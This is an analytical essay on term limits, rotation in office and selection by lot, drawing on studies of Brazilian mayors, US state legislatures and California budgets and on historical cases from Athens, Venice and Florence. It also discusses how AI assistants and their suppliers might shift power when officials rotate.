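The 4.2 per cent figure supports allowing a second term, but it doesn't measure how a two-term limit compares with no limit. For that comparison, Aruoba and colleagues cite Sieg and Yoon, who modelled governors with different abilities and ideologies. They estimated that a two-term limit leaves voters up to 6 per cent worse off than unlimited re-election, unless voters grow tired enough of long-serving politicians.

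### Brazilian mayors in their last term

*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2010) uses audits to measure theft, which budgets and approval ratings measure poorly. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. In the town of Itapetinga, the auditors found that officials had announced tenders for school lunches one hour before the deadline, and that only a firm owned by the mayor's brother had bid in time.

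Brazilian mayors may serve at most two terms in a row. In 476 audited municipalities, Ferraz and Finan linked 7.4 per cent of the audited money to corruption under second-term mayors, who could not run again immediately, and 5.5 per cent under first-term mayors, who could. The gap was about $55,000 for an average municipality. When they compared towns with close elections, as Coviello and Gagliarducci did in Italy, the gap remained, though some of those estimates were imprecise.

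Second-term mayors had also been in office longer, so the gap has two possible explanations. If mayors steal more because they no longer need votes, the term limit causes the extra theft. If they steal more because they have had time to learn how and to find accomplices, the limit stops the theft from getting worse.

Ferraz and Finan favour the first explanation, though they can't rule out the second. The gap was no smaller when they compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who had held the office some years earlier. They also found no gap in mismanagement that voters rarely notice, such as badly stored medicines. If second-term mayors had simply learned to break rules, they should have broken more of those rules too.

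In the Italian procurement data, by contrast, auctions drew more bidders under mayors who could not run again. The two studies measured different things, and an auction with several bidders does not rule out theft after the contract is signed.

In Brazil, mayors in their second and last term were about as corrupt as first-term mayors where the municipality had local media or a public prosecutor. Where it had no local media, second-term mayors were more corrupt, by nine percentage points. A town with a newspaper and a prosecutor may therefore be able to rotate its mayors without much more corruption.

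Legislators also do less when they cannot run again. Fowler describes research that compared US state legislators' last permitted terms with their own earlier terms, which rules out lasting differences in ability between people as an explanation. In their last terms, they sponsored about 6 per cent fewer bills, did about 8 per cent less committee work and missed more votes. They may have spent the time on constituents or on leisure, but the research doesn't show which.

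Term limits also may not reduce how much a legislature gets done overall, because newer members may do more. Fowler finds other reasons for concern, including greater polarisation, a shift of influence to staff and bureaucrats, and some evidence of slower economic growth. The growth evidence is weak, since states have tended to adopt legislative term limits when their economies were already declining.

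### Whether elections reward the right things

All these estimates are based on the assumption that the pressure to win re-election is good for voters. *Term limits and electoral accountability* (Smart and Sturm, 2013) presents a model in which that pressure can make even honest politicians useless to voters.

Suppose a governor must decide each term whether to build an expensive flood barrier. A barrier is worth building 30 per cent of the time. The governor knows when it is worth building, but the voters never find out. A public-spirited governor wants to build only when it is worthwhile. A biased governor with friends in construction wants to build 70 per cent of the time.

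Voters who see a new barrier have reason to suspect the governor of bias. If governors can stay in office for decades and care enough about staying, neither biased nor unbiased governors ever build one. Their decision is then right 70 per cent of the time, and voters learn nothing about which kind of governor they have elected.

A two-term limit makes re-election worth less, so governors of both kinds do what they actually want. Voters then remove anyone who builds. This costs them some public-spirited governors, but more of the biased ones. If half of all candidates are public-spirited, the share rises to 70 per cent among governors in their second term. The model's formula then gives the right decision about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent under a one-term limit and 70 per cent with no limit. (This assumes that the future counts for almost as much as the present.)

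The advantage disappears if only about one candidate in five is public-spirited, because biased governors then do too much damage when they act freely. It also disappears if voters can reliably find out whether the barrier was needed, because they could then re-elect governors for deciding correctly, and patient governors of both kinds would do so. Smart and Sturm's case is therefore strongest where officials know much more than voters.

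In this model, learning on the job can strengthen the case for a two-term limit. A governor who gets better at judging flood risk is no more useful to voters if she is too afraid of their reaction to build flood defenses. Under a term limit, she acts on what she has learned.

The Brazilian results are hard to reconcile with Smart and Sturm's model, in which governors serve voters better on average in their last term than in their first, because otherwise rational voters would never re-elect anybody. Smart and Sturm suggest that re-elected mayors may have other strengths, or that voters may be less rational than the model assumes. A mayor who is good at attracting businesses, for example, may also receive more kickbacks.

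Fowler gives more familiar examples of bad electoral incentives. Politicians may pay for conspicuous airport searches when intelligence work would prevent more attacks. They may imprison too many people, because voters will hear about a released prisoner who commits a crime but not about someone who stayed in prison needlessly. A politician who no longer needs votes can ignore these pressures, but she might also do less, or do what suits her. Fowler concludes that existing research can't show whether the harmful effects of electoral incentives outweigh the useful ones.

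### Average performance and rare disasters

Rotation is also meant to keep leaders from entrenching themselves, which these studies hardly measure. They compare ordinary terms in places where a governor or mayor who refused to leave would have faced courts and a national government. A small loss of competence or accountability in an average term could be worth accepting if rotation prevented a rare disaster.

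Suppose that a term limit reduces the value of good government by 6 per cent every year, the top of Sieg and Yoon's range, and that an entrenched ruler would destroy half of that value for 30 years, a loss equal to 15 years of good government. The limit then does as much good as harm if it prevents one such ruler every 250 years.

The figures for the ruler are invented, and an estimate for governors may not apply to a national leader. Almost any safeguard looks worthwhile if the disaster it guards against is bad enough, so the argument also requires evidence that limits prevent entrenchment. If the leaders most likely to entrench themselves are also the ones who get around the limit, it will remove good leaders without stopping the dangerous ones.

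### Whether AI can make newcomers competent sooner

AI could reduce the loss of competence when rotation replaces experienced officials with new ones. A new official could use an AI assistant to find precedents, check a budget or draft a bill, tasks a veteran may be able to do from memory.

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant, trained on the conversations of successful agents, suggested replies during chats with customers. Agents with access resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

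In the 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for novice and low-skilled agents at 34 per cent. According to AI Native Landscape, a site that summarises the study, agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

Later studies partly support this. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found that AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated participants. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers. An AI assistant may therefore narrow the gap between newcomers and veterans both by helping newcomers and by disrupting veterans' work.

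But AI does not always help the less able. *Verified, not generated* (2026) compares the conflicting results and finds that AI narrowed gaps when it supplied expertise weaker users lacked, or did a task it could do reliably. It did harm or widened gaps when users had to judge its advice themselves. On a task beyond the system's ability, for example, management consultants were less likely to reach the right answer with AI than without it. Newer systems can do much more, but a newcomer still has to recognise when their advice is wrong.

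Governing resembles customer support in some respects. Much official work, such as processing permits or assigning harbour berths, is routine and leaves good records. If a harbour master's job takes six years to learn, an AI assistant trained on decades of berth records might shorten that time considerably.

A support agent handles many similar problems and soon learns whether a customer is satisfied, but a governor's most important decisions are rarer and harder to judge. She may face one serious flood in a career, may not know for years whether she decided well, and has to choose between people who want different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI assistance helped agents most with moderately rare problems, which agents seldom see but for which the system still has enough data. A constitutional crisis may be too rare to provide enough data. An official's experience also includes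 knowing whom to trust and who owes her a favour, and an AI assistant can't easily supply relationships she has not yet formed.

Even a perfect assistant for beginners would restore only part of the competence lost through rotation. In the model of Alt and colleagues, suppose that inexperience makes one in five competent newcomers ineffective but affects no veterans. The chance of success in a governor's only term then falls from 30 to 24 per cent, and the competence effect rises to 36 points. An assistant that prevented all these failures would bring the effect back to 30 points. The rest would remain because voters have already removed the incompetent governors, and rotation brings in people whom they have not yet tested.

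An assistant good enough to make incompetent governors succeed would also shrink that difference, but voters would then find it harder to judge a governor's competence from her results.

The accountability effect would mostly remain. AI may make good work easier, but it gives a mayor in his last term no new reason to resist steering the school-lunch contract to his brother.

Newcomers may also perform well without becoming competent. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned to program, some with an AI coding tool. Those with the tool did 1.67 standard deviations better during training, but no better on a test without the tool immediately afterwards. A week later they had at most a small advantage. In the experiment on education gaps, people did much better on a later test without AI if they had worked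 through the original task themselves as well as using the assistant.

An official who has not learned the job can still do it as long as she has the AI assistant. But she depends on whoever supplies and configures it, and they may stay when she leaves. She could end up like the harbour master who signs whatever the chief clerk prepares.

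## Who gains power when officeholders must leave

Supporters of rotation assume that the officeholders who leave hold most of the power, rather than the people who stay, such as lobbyists and senior clerks. The best test of this assumption comes from the American states that limited their legislators' terms in the 1990s.

### What legislators and lobbyists reported

Twenty-one states adopted such limits in the early 1990s, mostly through citizen-proposed ballot measures. Legislators or courts later removed them in six. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures and Their Applicability* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reviews the results in the remaining fifteen, where the most common limit is eight years in each chamber. Turnover was sometimes very high. In 1998, 60 per cent of the members of Michigan's lower house were new.

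In February 2002, four political scientists mailed a questionnaire to all 7,430 US state legislators. About 40 per cent replied, according to the archive entry for the *2002 State Legislative Survey* (2008), and the researchers weighted the replies to correct for differences in who answered. Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) report in *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* that term limits had almost no effect on the demographics or ideology of the people who won office. But they found that governors and the bureaucracy had more influence over legislation in states with term limits, while majority party leaders and committee chairs had less. Legislators under term limits also felt less bound to the voters of their own districts.

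These results are legislators' opinions, and they compare different states at a single point in time. If voters were more supportive of term limits in states where the governor already dominated the legislature, those legislatures were weak before the limits were adopted.

Lobbyists described a similar shift. *On the Outside Looking In* (2001) surveyed them in five states with term limits and found a strong consensus that influence had moved from the legislature to the governor, administrative agencies and interest groups. Lobbyists deal with all of these institutions, and many could remember how things had worked before the limits. But the survey covered no states without limits, so it can't separate the effect of limits from other changes in the 1990s.

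Perceptions of who gained power varied. LSE USAPP (2017), a political science blog, mentions research in which heads of state agencies rated term-limited legislators as more influential in lawmaking than legislators in states without term limits. Agency heads are among those supposed to gain power from term limits, so their disagreement is a reason to examine what legislatures did as well as how people perceived them.

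### What California's records add

In 1990 California's voters passed Proposition 140, which limited legislators to six years in the Assembly and eight in the Senate. In 2012 they replaced these limits with a total limit of 12 years. *Adapting to Term Limits* (Cain and Kousser, 2004) used archives to measure how the original limits changed the legislature's dealings with the governor.

Each January the governor proposes a budget, which the legislature can rewrite. Cain and Kousser added up every line-by-line difference between the governor's proposal and the final budget in three areas of spending. They paired each of two budgets from before term limits with one from after. Democrats held both the governorship and the legislature in one pair, and a Republican governor faced a Democratic legislature in the other.

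| Changes to the governor's proposal, as a share of final spending | Before limits, 1980–81 (Democrat) | After limits, 2000–01 (Democrat) | Before limits, 1987–88 (Republican) | After limits, 1997–98 (Republican) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 31.8% | 8.7% | 21.2% | 3.7% |
| Higher education | 7.7% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Business services | 7.4% | 17.9% | 7.5% | 13.6% |
| All three | 19.5% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 6.8% |

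Cain and Kousser conclude from the totals that the legislature lost about half its power to rewrite the budget. But the whole decline comes from health care. Legislators changed slightly more of the higher education budget than before, and much more of the small budget for business services. Something peculiar to health spending could explain much of the result. In support of their conclusion, Cain and Kousser cite earlier work by Kousser that found the same decline in Colorado, Maine and Oregon, which had adopted term limits, and a rise in legislative power in Illinois and New Mexico, which had not.

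The legislature also supervised the executive less after Proposition 140. Before the measure, it attached about 199 requests for information from agencies to each year's budget. The average fell to 119 in the first six years afterwards and stayed near that level. Legislators ordered fewer audits of state agencies in the early 1990s. The number of audits later recovered, but they covered fewer departments than before.

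Inexperience can't explain the first part of this decline, because the limits forced nobody out of the Assembly until 1996. Cain and Kousser suggest that veteran members lost interest in unglamorous work once they knew their careers would be short. Agencies could also safely ignore them. One Senate committee chair complained that bureaucrats stall because "they know we won't be around".

Proposition 140 also cut the legislature's budget, and its nonpartisan expert staff bore most of the cuts. With fewer analysts, the legislature would probably have asked fewer questions even without term limits. The California figures therefore measure the combined effect of limiting terms and dismissing experts.

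It is also unclear whether the shift in power changed the laws. Niemi and Rulison found no good evidence that legislatures with term limits pass better or worse policies than those without. In California, bills became broader and more complex, perhaps because new members relied more on professional drafters.

### Newcomers and the people who write their bills

Hardwick (2024), in *Limiting More Than Terms?*, surveyed 110 heads of state agencies and found that legislators with term limits asked agencies for information less often than those without. After adjusting for differences between agencies and states, she estimated that the chance of an agency head receiving such requests at least weekly was 12 per cent in a state without limits and 5 per cent in a state with them. This contradicts the usual explanation for the agencies' gains, which is that inexperienced legislators have to ask career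 officials what to do.

Her sample is small, since only about one in seven of the officials she contacted gave complete answers. Still, her result fits the California records and suggests that agencies may gain power because nobody questions their officials, who can then do much as they like without ever advising a legislator.

According to *Constraining Bureaucrats Today Knowing You'll Be Gone Tomorrow*, term-limited legislatures compensate by writing laws that leave agencies less discretion, because their members won't be around to supervise later. This is sensible, but it works only if legislators can write detailed laws themselves.

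Outside organisations and state agencies often write the bills that legislators introduce. *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) used California's records from 1993 to 2014, which list the outside organisations that draft bills and find a legislator to introduce them. These organisations were behind 40 per cent of the bills introduced and more than 60 per cent of those that became law. Legislators used fewer of these bills as they gained experience. *Bureaucrats as Lawmakers* (2020) traced 9 per cent of bills and 21 per cent of laws in 11 states to requests from state agencies, and found the practice more common in less professional legislatures. Hertel-Fernandez's *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* found that lawmakers were more likely to use bills drafted by a pro-business group when they lacked the time and resources to write their own.

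These findings help settle a dispute about lobbyists. The Cato Institute, which supports term limits, argues that lobbyists lose influence because they can no longer depend on old friendships with senior members. Niemi and Rulison agree that limits disrupt these friendships and that newcomers are more suspicious of lobbyists, but add that newcomers rely more on lobbyists for information. Both effects can be real because lobbyists gain influence in different ways. Rotation weakens influence built on a long personal relationship, as in Abbink's bribery game. It does much less against a lobbyist whose influence comes from having a finished bill ready when a new member needs one.

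The evidence suggests that rotation generally moves power to people who do not rotate. They can have far more experience than the officeholders. In a chamber where everyone serves three two-year terms and then leaves, members begin each session with an average of two years' service. The agency heads in Hardwick's survey had worked for their states for an average of 17 years.

Governors are a partial exception, because nearly three-quarters of the states limit their terms too. They still gain power because they command a permanent bureaucracy and can veto bills. Long service gives people power only when they also control something that newcomers need, such as information, drafts or the authority to act.

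### AI as the permanent staff

An AI system could control all the information and drafts. Suppose the port buys a program to keep the berth book. At first it only answers questions about past assignments. Then it starts proposing the next day's berths, and the harbour master checks each proposal against her own judgement. After two or three handovers, nobody in the office has ever assigned berths without it. A new master who wonders why one company always gets the deep-water berth asks the program, which generates an explanation from records that only it can search quickly.

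An officeholder can still legally refuse any proposal, but refusing takes time and knowledge, and a new one has little of either. When terms are short, some officeholders are always new. California's legislators relied less on other people's drafts as they gained experience. If other officials do the same, rotation increases reliance on drafts by repeatedly replacing experienced officials with newcomers.

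This can happen without the program wanting anything. In one respect the program is safer than a human clerk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems, as long as people control them, don't take bribes or build a power base of their own. Governments that want obedient administrators will find this attractive. But if the supplier writes the program's instructions, decides when to update it and sets the price of renewing the contract, the supplier has the clerk's power without holding the clerk's office. The supplier may also serve a hundred other ports, so a single change to the program would alter decisions in all of them.

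AI could also weaken other permanent powers. It gives newcomers some of the help they would otherwise get from veterans, and a legislator who can use it to draft a bill in an afternoon has less need of one from a business group. Some of the lobbyists' influence might then pass to the AI's supplier. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the supplier has an interest in the bill, as it probably would if the bill concerned data centres or AI liability.

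Some officials already use AI in this way. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters and learned only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he quite often asked AI services for a second opinion. Neither case shows that officials depend on AI, and Kristersson presumably had already formed his own view when he asked.

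Cain and Kousser's budget method suggests a better measure. An auditor could compare AI drafts with officials' final decisions and track the share of the drafts that officials change. A fall from 20 per cent to 8 per cent would mean either that the drafts had improved or that officials had stopped reading them closely. To find out which, the auditor could plant a few errors in the drafts and count how many the officials catch. Comparing new officials with experienced ones would indicate whether rotation makes the problem worse.

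### Whether a state would still heed people it did not need

So far, voters have kept their power over elected officials, even if those officials have lost some of their own. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could also weaken the voters. They say governments serve citizens because citizens can vote them out and because governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. They think the second reason may matter more, but that people overlook it because every state so far has needed its citizens in these ways.

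If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, most tax revenue would come from AI profits rather than wages. A government would then lose less by neglecting schools or restricting rights. Politicians would still win elections and pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Citizens would find it harder to follow or challenge the results. Politicians could still leave office on schedule, but each new group would depend on the systems as much as the last.

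Their main historical comparison is with rentier states, whose income comes largely from oil or other resources. Such governments need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their people. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments spend heavily on benefits and public jobs for citizens. But those citizens lack the power to replace their rulers, so the comparison is better evidence that people could lose their political voice than that they would become poor.

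Norway is harder for the argument to explain. It earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. Pensioners are also hard to explain. They do little paid work and almost none of them could serve in an army, yet politicians court them eagerly because they vote, so votes evidently give people some influence even without economic or military power. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers and soldiers who would defend their rights, and that nobody would be left to defend them if the state needed no one. The existing examples can't settle this, because even Norway and Saudi Arabia still need people to run them.

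*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Advanced AI depends on electricity, chip factories, courts that enforce contracts and a public that tolerates data centres. If the institutions behind these decay, progress might stall before the state could do without its citizens. The objection is fair against the most extreme scenarios, in which people lose everything, but weaker against milder ones, which require only enough progress for AI to supply much of a state's revenue and administration. An economy can also boom while voters lose influence, so political decline need not interrupt AI progress.

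### Whether public ownership would help

One response to the whole problem is for the public to own the records and the AI tools, and to give every new official the same access as the last. Nobody could then take them away or charge the office a high price to use them. A port, for example, would keep its berth records even if it changed suppliers.

This would solve part of the problem. A supplier that doesn't own the records has less to bargain with, and rival shipping companies could study the records for signs of favouritism. But the city owned the berth book when the chief clerk ran it, and the government owned J. Edgar Hoover's files. Both men still had power because they kept the records and knew what was in them.

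California's Legislative Analyst's Office is a human counterpart to a publicly owned AI system. It employs nonpartisan experts who serve whichever legislators are in office. New members most needed this kind of shared knowledge, but Proposition 140 cut such staff while imposing the term limits that made them more necessary. Rotation itself can also destroy shared institutions. Robert Hertzberg, an Assembly speaker, created an Office of Oversight to help members investigate the executive. When he reached his term limit in 2002, the office "got lost in the shuffle of new Speakers", according to one of Cain and Kousser's interviewees. A public AI system would need funding that a hostile or indifferent successor could not easily withdraw.

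Access to knowledge also does little good if officeholders don't use it. In Hardwick's survey, new legislators asked agencies for information less often than experienced legislators did, even though the agencies had the knowledge that newcomers lacked. Asking a computer is easier than asking an agency head, so new legislators might consult an AI system more often. They might also be more likely to accept its answer without asking anyone else.

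Even a well-funded and well-used system could pass old faults on to new officials. If earlier masters gave the best berths to one company in return for favours, a program trained on their decisions would probably recommend the same company. The original capture would carry over almost entirely, even if every new master were honest. Public ownership makes it possible to find and correct such a pattern, but only if someone looks for it.

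A new official should therefore be able to read the original records without going through the AI system, see the instructions it follows, and put the same question to a second system built by someone else. She would also need a few human experts who answer to her and know the work well enough to tell her when both systems are wrong. Those experts would be permanent staff too, and might come to run the office themselves, but she could at least compare their advice with the systems' answers.

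## Choosing officeholders by lot

A term limit forces a harbour master to leave, but it doesn't stop him from arranging for his nephew to take over, much as some presidents have installed loyal successors. If the city instead draws the next master by lot from everyone qualified, the departing one can't promise the job to anybody, and shipping companies can't befriend his successor in advance because they don't know who it will be.

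If an office is filled by a fair draw, the chance that it is still captured just after the handover equals the share of eligible people who would keep serving the previous officeholder's friends. If that share is one in 20, the chance is 5 per cent, however hard the previous officeholder tries to influence the result. The weak points are then the list of eligible people, which somebody has to compile, and the new officeholder's time in office, when anyone may approach her.

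### Athens

In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athens filled most of its public offices by lot. *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* (Owen and Smith, 2018) describes how the city combined the lot with very short terms. An annual draw chose the 500 members of the council, which prepared the assembly's business and oversaw the administration. Fifty members at a time did the main work for a tenth of the year, and a daily draw picked one of them as chairman, so nobody held the chair long enough to be worth winning over.

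The courts were even harder to corrupt. Athens drew 6,000 citizens by lot each year as potential jurors, then used further draws to sort them into groups and assign each group to a courtroom. A court had between 501 and 1,501 jurors and sat for one day. A rich defendant could not know which jurors would hear his case, so he would have had to bribe about half of all 6,000 if he expected the rest to vote against him.

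Athens also drew its council members equally from ten tribes, 50 from each. The reformer Cleisthenes had created these tribes in 507 BC by regrouping villages and city neighbourhoods. They cut across the kinship networks through which aristocratic families controlled their dependants.

Athenians did not trust the lot to choose military commanders, so they elected ten generals each year and let them stand again without limit. According to Plutarch, Pericles won the post 15 years in a row, and the historian Thucydides thought Athens in those years was a democracy in name but ruled by its leading man. Yet Athenians removed and fined Pericles in 430 BC, during a plague and a war with Sparta, and re-elected him the following year. Like Franklin Roosevelt, he was dominant but not entrenched. Much of his influence came from persuading the assembly, where any citizen could speak, so no rule about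 filling offices could have removed that influence.

### Venice

Venice used the lot in choosing its doge, who ruled for life. Several early doges made their sons co-rulers, until the city banned the practice in the eleventh century. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, Venetians chose each doge through a procedure that alternated draws with votes. First, 30 members of the Great Council were drawn by lot, and a second draw reduced them to nine. Those nine then started a series of committees.

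| Size of committee | Number of people it elected | Number left after a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 | 12 |
| 12 | 25 | 9 |
| 9 | 45 | 11 |
| 11 | 41 | 41 (no draw) |

The final 41 elected the doge, who needed at least 25 of their votes.

The draws made it hard to know whom to bribe, and the votes kept out people whom nobody respected. Each person elected by a committee of nine needed seven votes. A faction with half the seats in the Great Council had about a 9 per cent chance of getting at least seven of the first nine places, and a faction with 30 per cent of the seats had less than a 0.5 per cent chance.

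Venice therefore had a succession that the doge did not control, but no rotation at the top. It dealt with long tenure by keeping the doge weak, and no family made the office hereditary. The doge could not open state letters without his councillors, who served short terms, and after his death a commission examined his conduct and could fine his heirs.

But the draw began with the members of the Great Council, and from 1297 Venice increasingly restricted membership to a fixed group of noble families. The lot helped stop any one of these families from dominating the rest, but everyone else remained excluded for 500 years. The result resembled the party collusion that Kouroutakis describes, in which the top office changes hands but the system stays closed.

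### Florence and the Medici

Florence replaced all nine members of the Signoria, its chief executive body, every two months. Officials drew the new members' names from bags, and the city temporarily barred recent members and their close relatives from serving. Even so, the Medici, a banking family, dominated Florence from 1434 to 1494.

The Medici kept power in Florence mainly by controlling whose names went into the bags from which officeholders were drawn. A committee of citizens voted on who was fit for office, and officials called *accoppiatori* sorted the approved names. When Cosimo de' Medici returned from exile in 1434, his supporters let trusted *accoppiatori* handpick the few names that went into the bags for the Signoria, the city's governing council. The draws continued every two months, and Cosimo headed the Signoria only three times, for six months in all.

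The Signoria needed six of its nine votes to act. If Medici supporters had made up half the names in the bags, a draw would have given them six or more seats about 25 per cent of the time, and the chance of this happening in all six draws of a year would have been less than one in 3,000. With 90 per cent of the names, they would have won six or more seats in 99 per cent of draws, and in all six draws of a year 95 per cent of the time. (The percentages are illustrative, and the calculation treats each name as a separate draw from a large bag.)

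In 1455 critics of the Medici family won a return to ordinary draws. Three years later Luca Pitti, a Medici ally, summoned the citizens to a square guarded by soldiers, where the assembly approved changes that restored hand-picking. The Medici evidently thought control of the draw justified a show of force, though they also relied on their money and foreign allies.

Florence is the clearest case in which rotation and a real lottery both failed to prevent entrenched power. Carry-over was close to 1 because almost any name drawn from the bag belonged to a faithful agent of the Medici. Two-month terms may even have helped the family, since no member of the Signoria had time to become a rival.

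Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023) report in *Mini-Public Selection* that, between 2017 and 2018, an employee who was supposed to recruit members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly at random recruited seven from his personal contacts. Seven people could hardly have controlled an assembly of about 100, but activists who opposed its recommendations used the lapse to question whether it was biased.

### The modern case for lot

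The philosopher Alexander Guerrero wants to replace elected legislatures with randomly chosen ones, a system he calls lottocracy. As Slater (2025) summarises it in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, each legislature would handle a single subject, such as agriculture or tax, and have about 300 members drawn from the whole population. Members would serve three-year terms, with 100 replaced each year, and hear from experts before making laws.

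Guerrero's main argument is that companies have much less to gain from capturing legislators chosen by lot. A rising politician can be an excellent investment for a company because she may influence many kinds of law for decades. A member of a 300-person legislature chosen by lot has one vote on one subject for three years, and she has no campaign to pay for.

The model of captured years from the Italian case gives a rough idea of the protection. If outsiders capture each member at a rate of 0.1 a year, about 14 per cent of those on three-year terms, or 41 members out of 300, are captured at any moment. That is too few to pass a law unless the others are closely divided. But the model assumes that outsiders win over members one at a time, while an expert who misleads the whole chamber can influence all 300 in an afternoon.

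Lachlan Umbers, another philosopher, raises this objection in work that Slater describes. Wealthy interests could pay for favourable research and distort what members hear. Members might also be easier to mislead than career politicians because they have less experience of political decisions. The evidence from American term limits gives his concern some support, since legislators used fewer bills written by outside groups as they gained experience.

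Samuel Bagg, a political theorist, defends a narrower use of the lot in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*. He values it mainly as protection against capture by elites, and thinks randomly chosen citizens are better suited to overseeing officials than to making laws. An oversight jury could judge, for instance, whether politicians have drawn electoral boundaries to suit themselves. Such a jury needs less expertise than a legislature, and it takes the decision away from the people with the strongest reason to abuse it.

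A lottery might also change how leaders see themselves. Someone who wins a draw knows that she was lucky, so she may be less likely to conclude that she deserves power than someone who wins a hard contest. Joël Berger, Margit Osterloh, Katja Rost and Thomas Ehrmann tested this in a laboratory experiment, *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), which compared leaders selected by competition, by lottery, and by a lottery among the best performers. Combining competition with a lottery reduced the tendency of overconfident leaders to abuse their position.

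The result suggests that a city could keep some of the benefits of selecting for ability by testing candidates and then drawing lots among those who pass. Venice did something similar by alternating votes and draws. But the leaders in the experiment held power only briefly, and a modest person chosen by lot may become less modest after three years of flattery. Whoever writes the test would also control who is eligible for the draw.

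### How long members should serve, and what they should decide

Supporters of choosing officeholders by lot disagree about term length. In the discussion under Equality by Lot's *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition*, Simon Threlkeld, who has proposed citizen juries since the 1990s, objects to Guerrero's three-year terms and pay of $100,000 a year. He argues that members would become richer than most of the people they represent, would spend their days with experts and lobbyists, and might accept jobs for themselves or their relatives when they leave. The reviewer, Yoram Gat, replies that members on short terms can't turn their own ideas into policy, so the professionals around them take control.

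Both concerns are reasonable, and term limits for elected legislators pose the same dilemma. Owen and Smith would both shorten the service and narrow the job. They were responding to John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright, who proposed replacing one of two elected chambers with a chamber drawn by lot. Its members would serve for five years, or for two with the option of renewal, and could keep their preferred committee seats as they gained seniority. Owen and Smith expect lobbyists to concentrate on the senior members. Parties watch their elected legislators and limit what each can do alone, but a randomly chosen member would face the same lobbyists without that protection.

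They therefore want to combine selection by lot with rapid rotation and a narrow mandate. Athenian jurors decided cases that others had brought, and modern citizens' assemblies usually answer a question set by a government. A body that also chooses its own agenda has to collect ideas, rank them and drop most of them. Members whose favourite issues might be dropped have a reason to form factions, and somebody has to lead the process. Factions and leaders give outsiders a few key people to target.

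Their alternative starts with a pool of 6,000 citizens, like the Athenian one, that changes every one to two years. When a bill needs scrutiny, one draw would select an assembly of 150 to 300 people from the pool, and another would decide which bill each assembly considers. An assembly might sit for up to about 25 days, and its members would be ineligible for the next session.

This design answers part of Gat's objection, because judging a finished bill takes less experience than writing one. It doesn't settle who writes the bills. Owen and Smith suggest that the elected chamber might do it, in which case the people chosen by lot would check elected politicians but not replace them. An independent agency would also have to choose the advisory board that oversees briefing materials and expert witnesses. Owen and Smith admit that interest groups could capture this part of the process, and propose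 to reduce the danger by choosing the discussion leaders at random too.

Owen and Smith's historical argument is weaker. They say they can find no effective example of a body chosen by lot that set an agenda, but Florence's Signoria, whose members' names were drawn from a bag, had the right to initiate laws. The Medici gained control of it by choosing which names went into the bag, and a narrower mandate would not have prevented that.

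### Whether the public would still rule

Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati object to lottocracy even if nobody captures it. In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), they defend elections as a way for all citizens to take part in self-government. Under lottocracy, citizens who are not drawn cannot vote for officeholders or remove them. Lafont calls this a "rule of the minority" (quoted in Slater) because a few hundred people decide for everyone, even if those few hundred closely resemble the population.

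Lafont also presents a dilemma, which the philosopher Eric Shoemaker summarises on Equality by Lot. If the assembly agrees with the public after its discussions, it wasn't needed, and if it disagrees, it imposes a law on people who have not been through the same discussions and don't accept the result.

Shoemaker replies that agreement with public opinion is a poor test of democracy. A government can produce that agreement through propaganda, and even an unaccountable king can pass popular laws. He would rather follow what a representative group concludes after careful study than what people say when a pollster surprises them with a question.

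This argument defends the quality of an assembly's decisions better than its right to make them. A citizen may accept that 300 people studied a tax bill carefully and still want a way to remove them from office. A lottery gives her no way to do so, which eliminates the accountability effect. It also eliminates the selection part of the competence effect, since voters cannot keep the members who did well. In both respects, an official chosen by lot is like a governor limited to one term in the model of Alt and colleagues.

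Selection by lot can be combined with voting, however. In Ireland, assemblies made recommendations on same-sex marriage and abortion, which then went to national referendums. The assemblies helped decide what was put to a vote, and voters made the final decision. This answers much of Lafont's objection, although no country could hold a referendum on every law.

### How a modern assembly draws its members

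Athens could draw from thousands of willing jurors. Modern organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen people, and most decline. The pool of people who accept tends to include too many graduates, for example, so a plain draw from it would produce an unrepresentative panel. In an example from *Mini-Public Selection*, 18 per cent of the public but only 5 per cent of the pool are not very concerned about climate change, so a plain draw of 100 people would include about five of them instead of 18.

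Organisers therefore set quotas, such as 16 to 20 unconcerned people on a panel of 100, and use a computer program to find a panel that meets all of them. Many panels may qualify, and how the program chooses among them determines each volunteer's chance of a seat.

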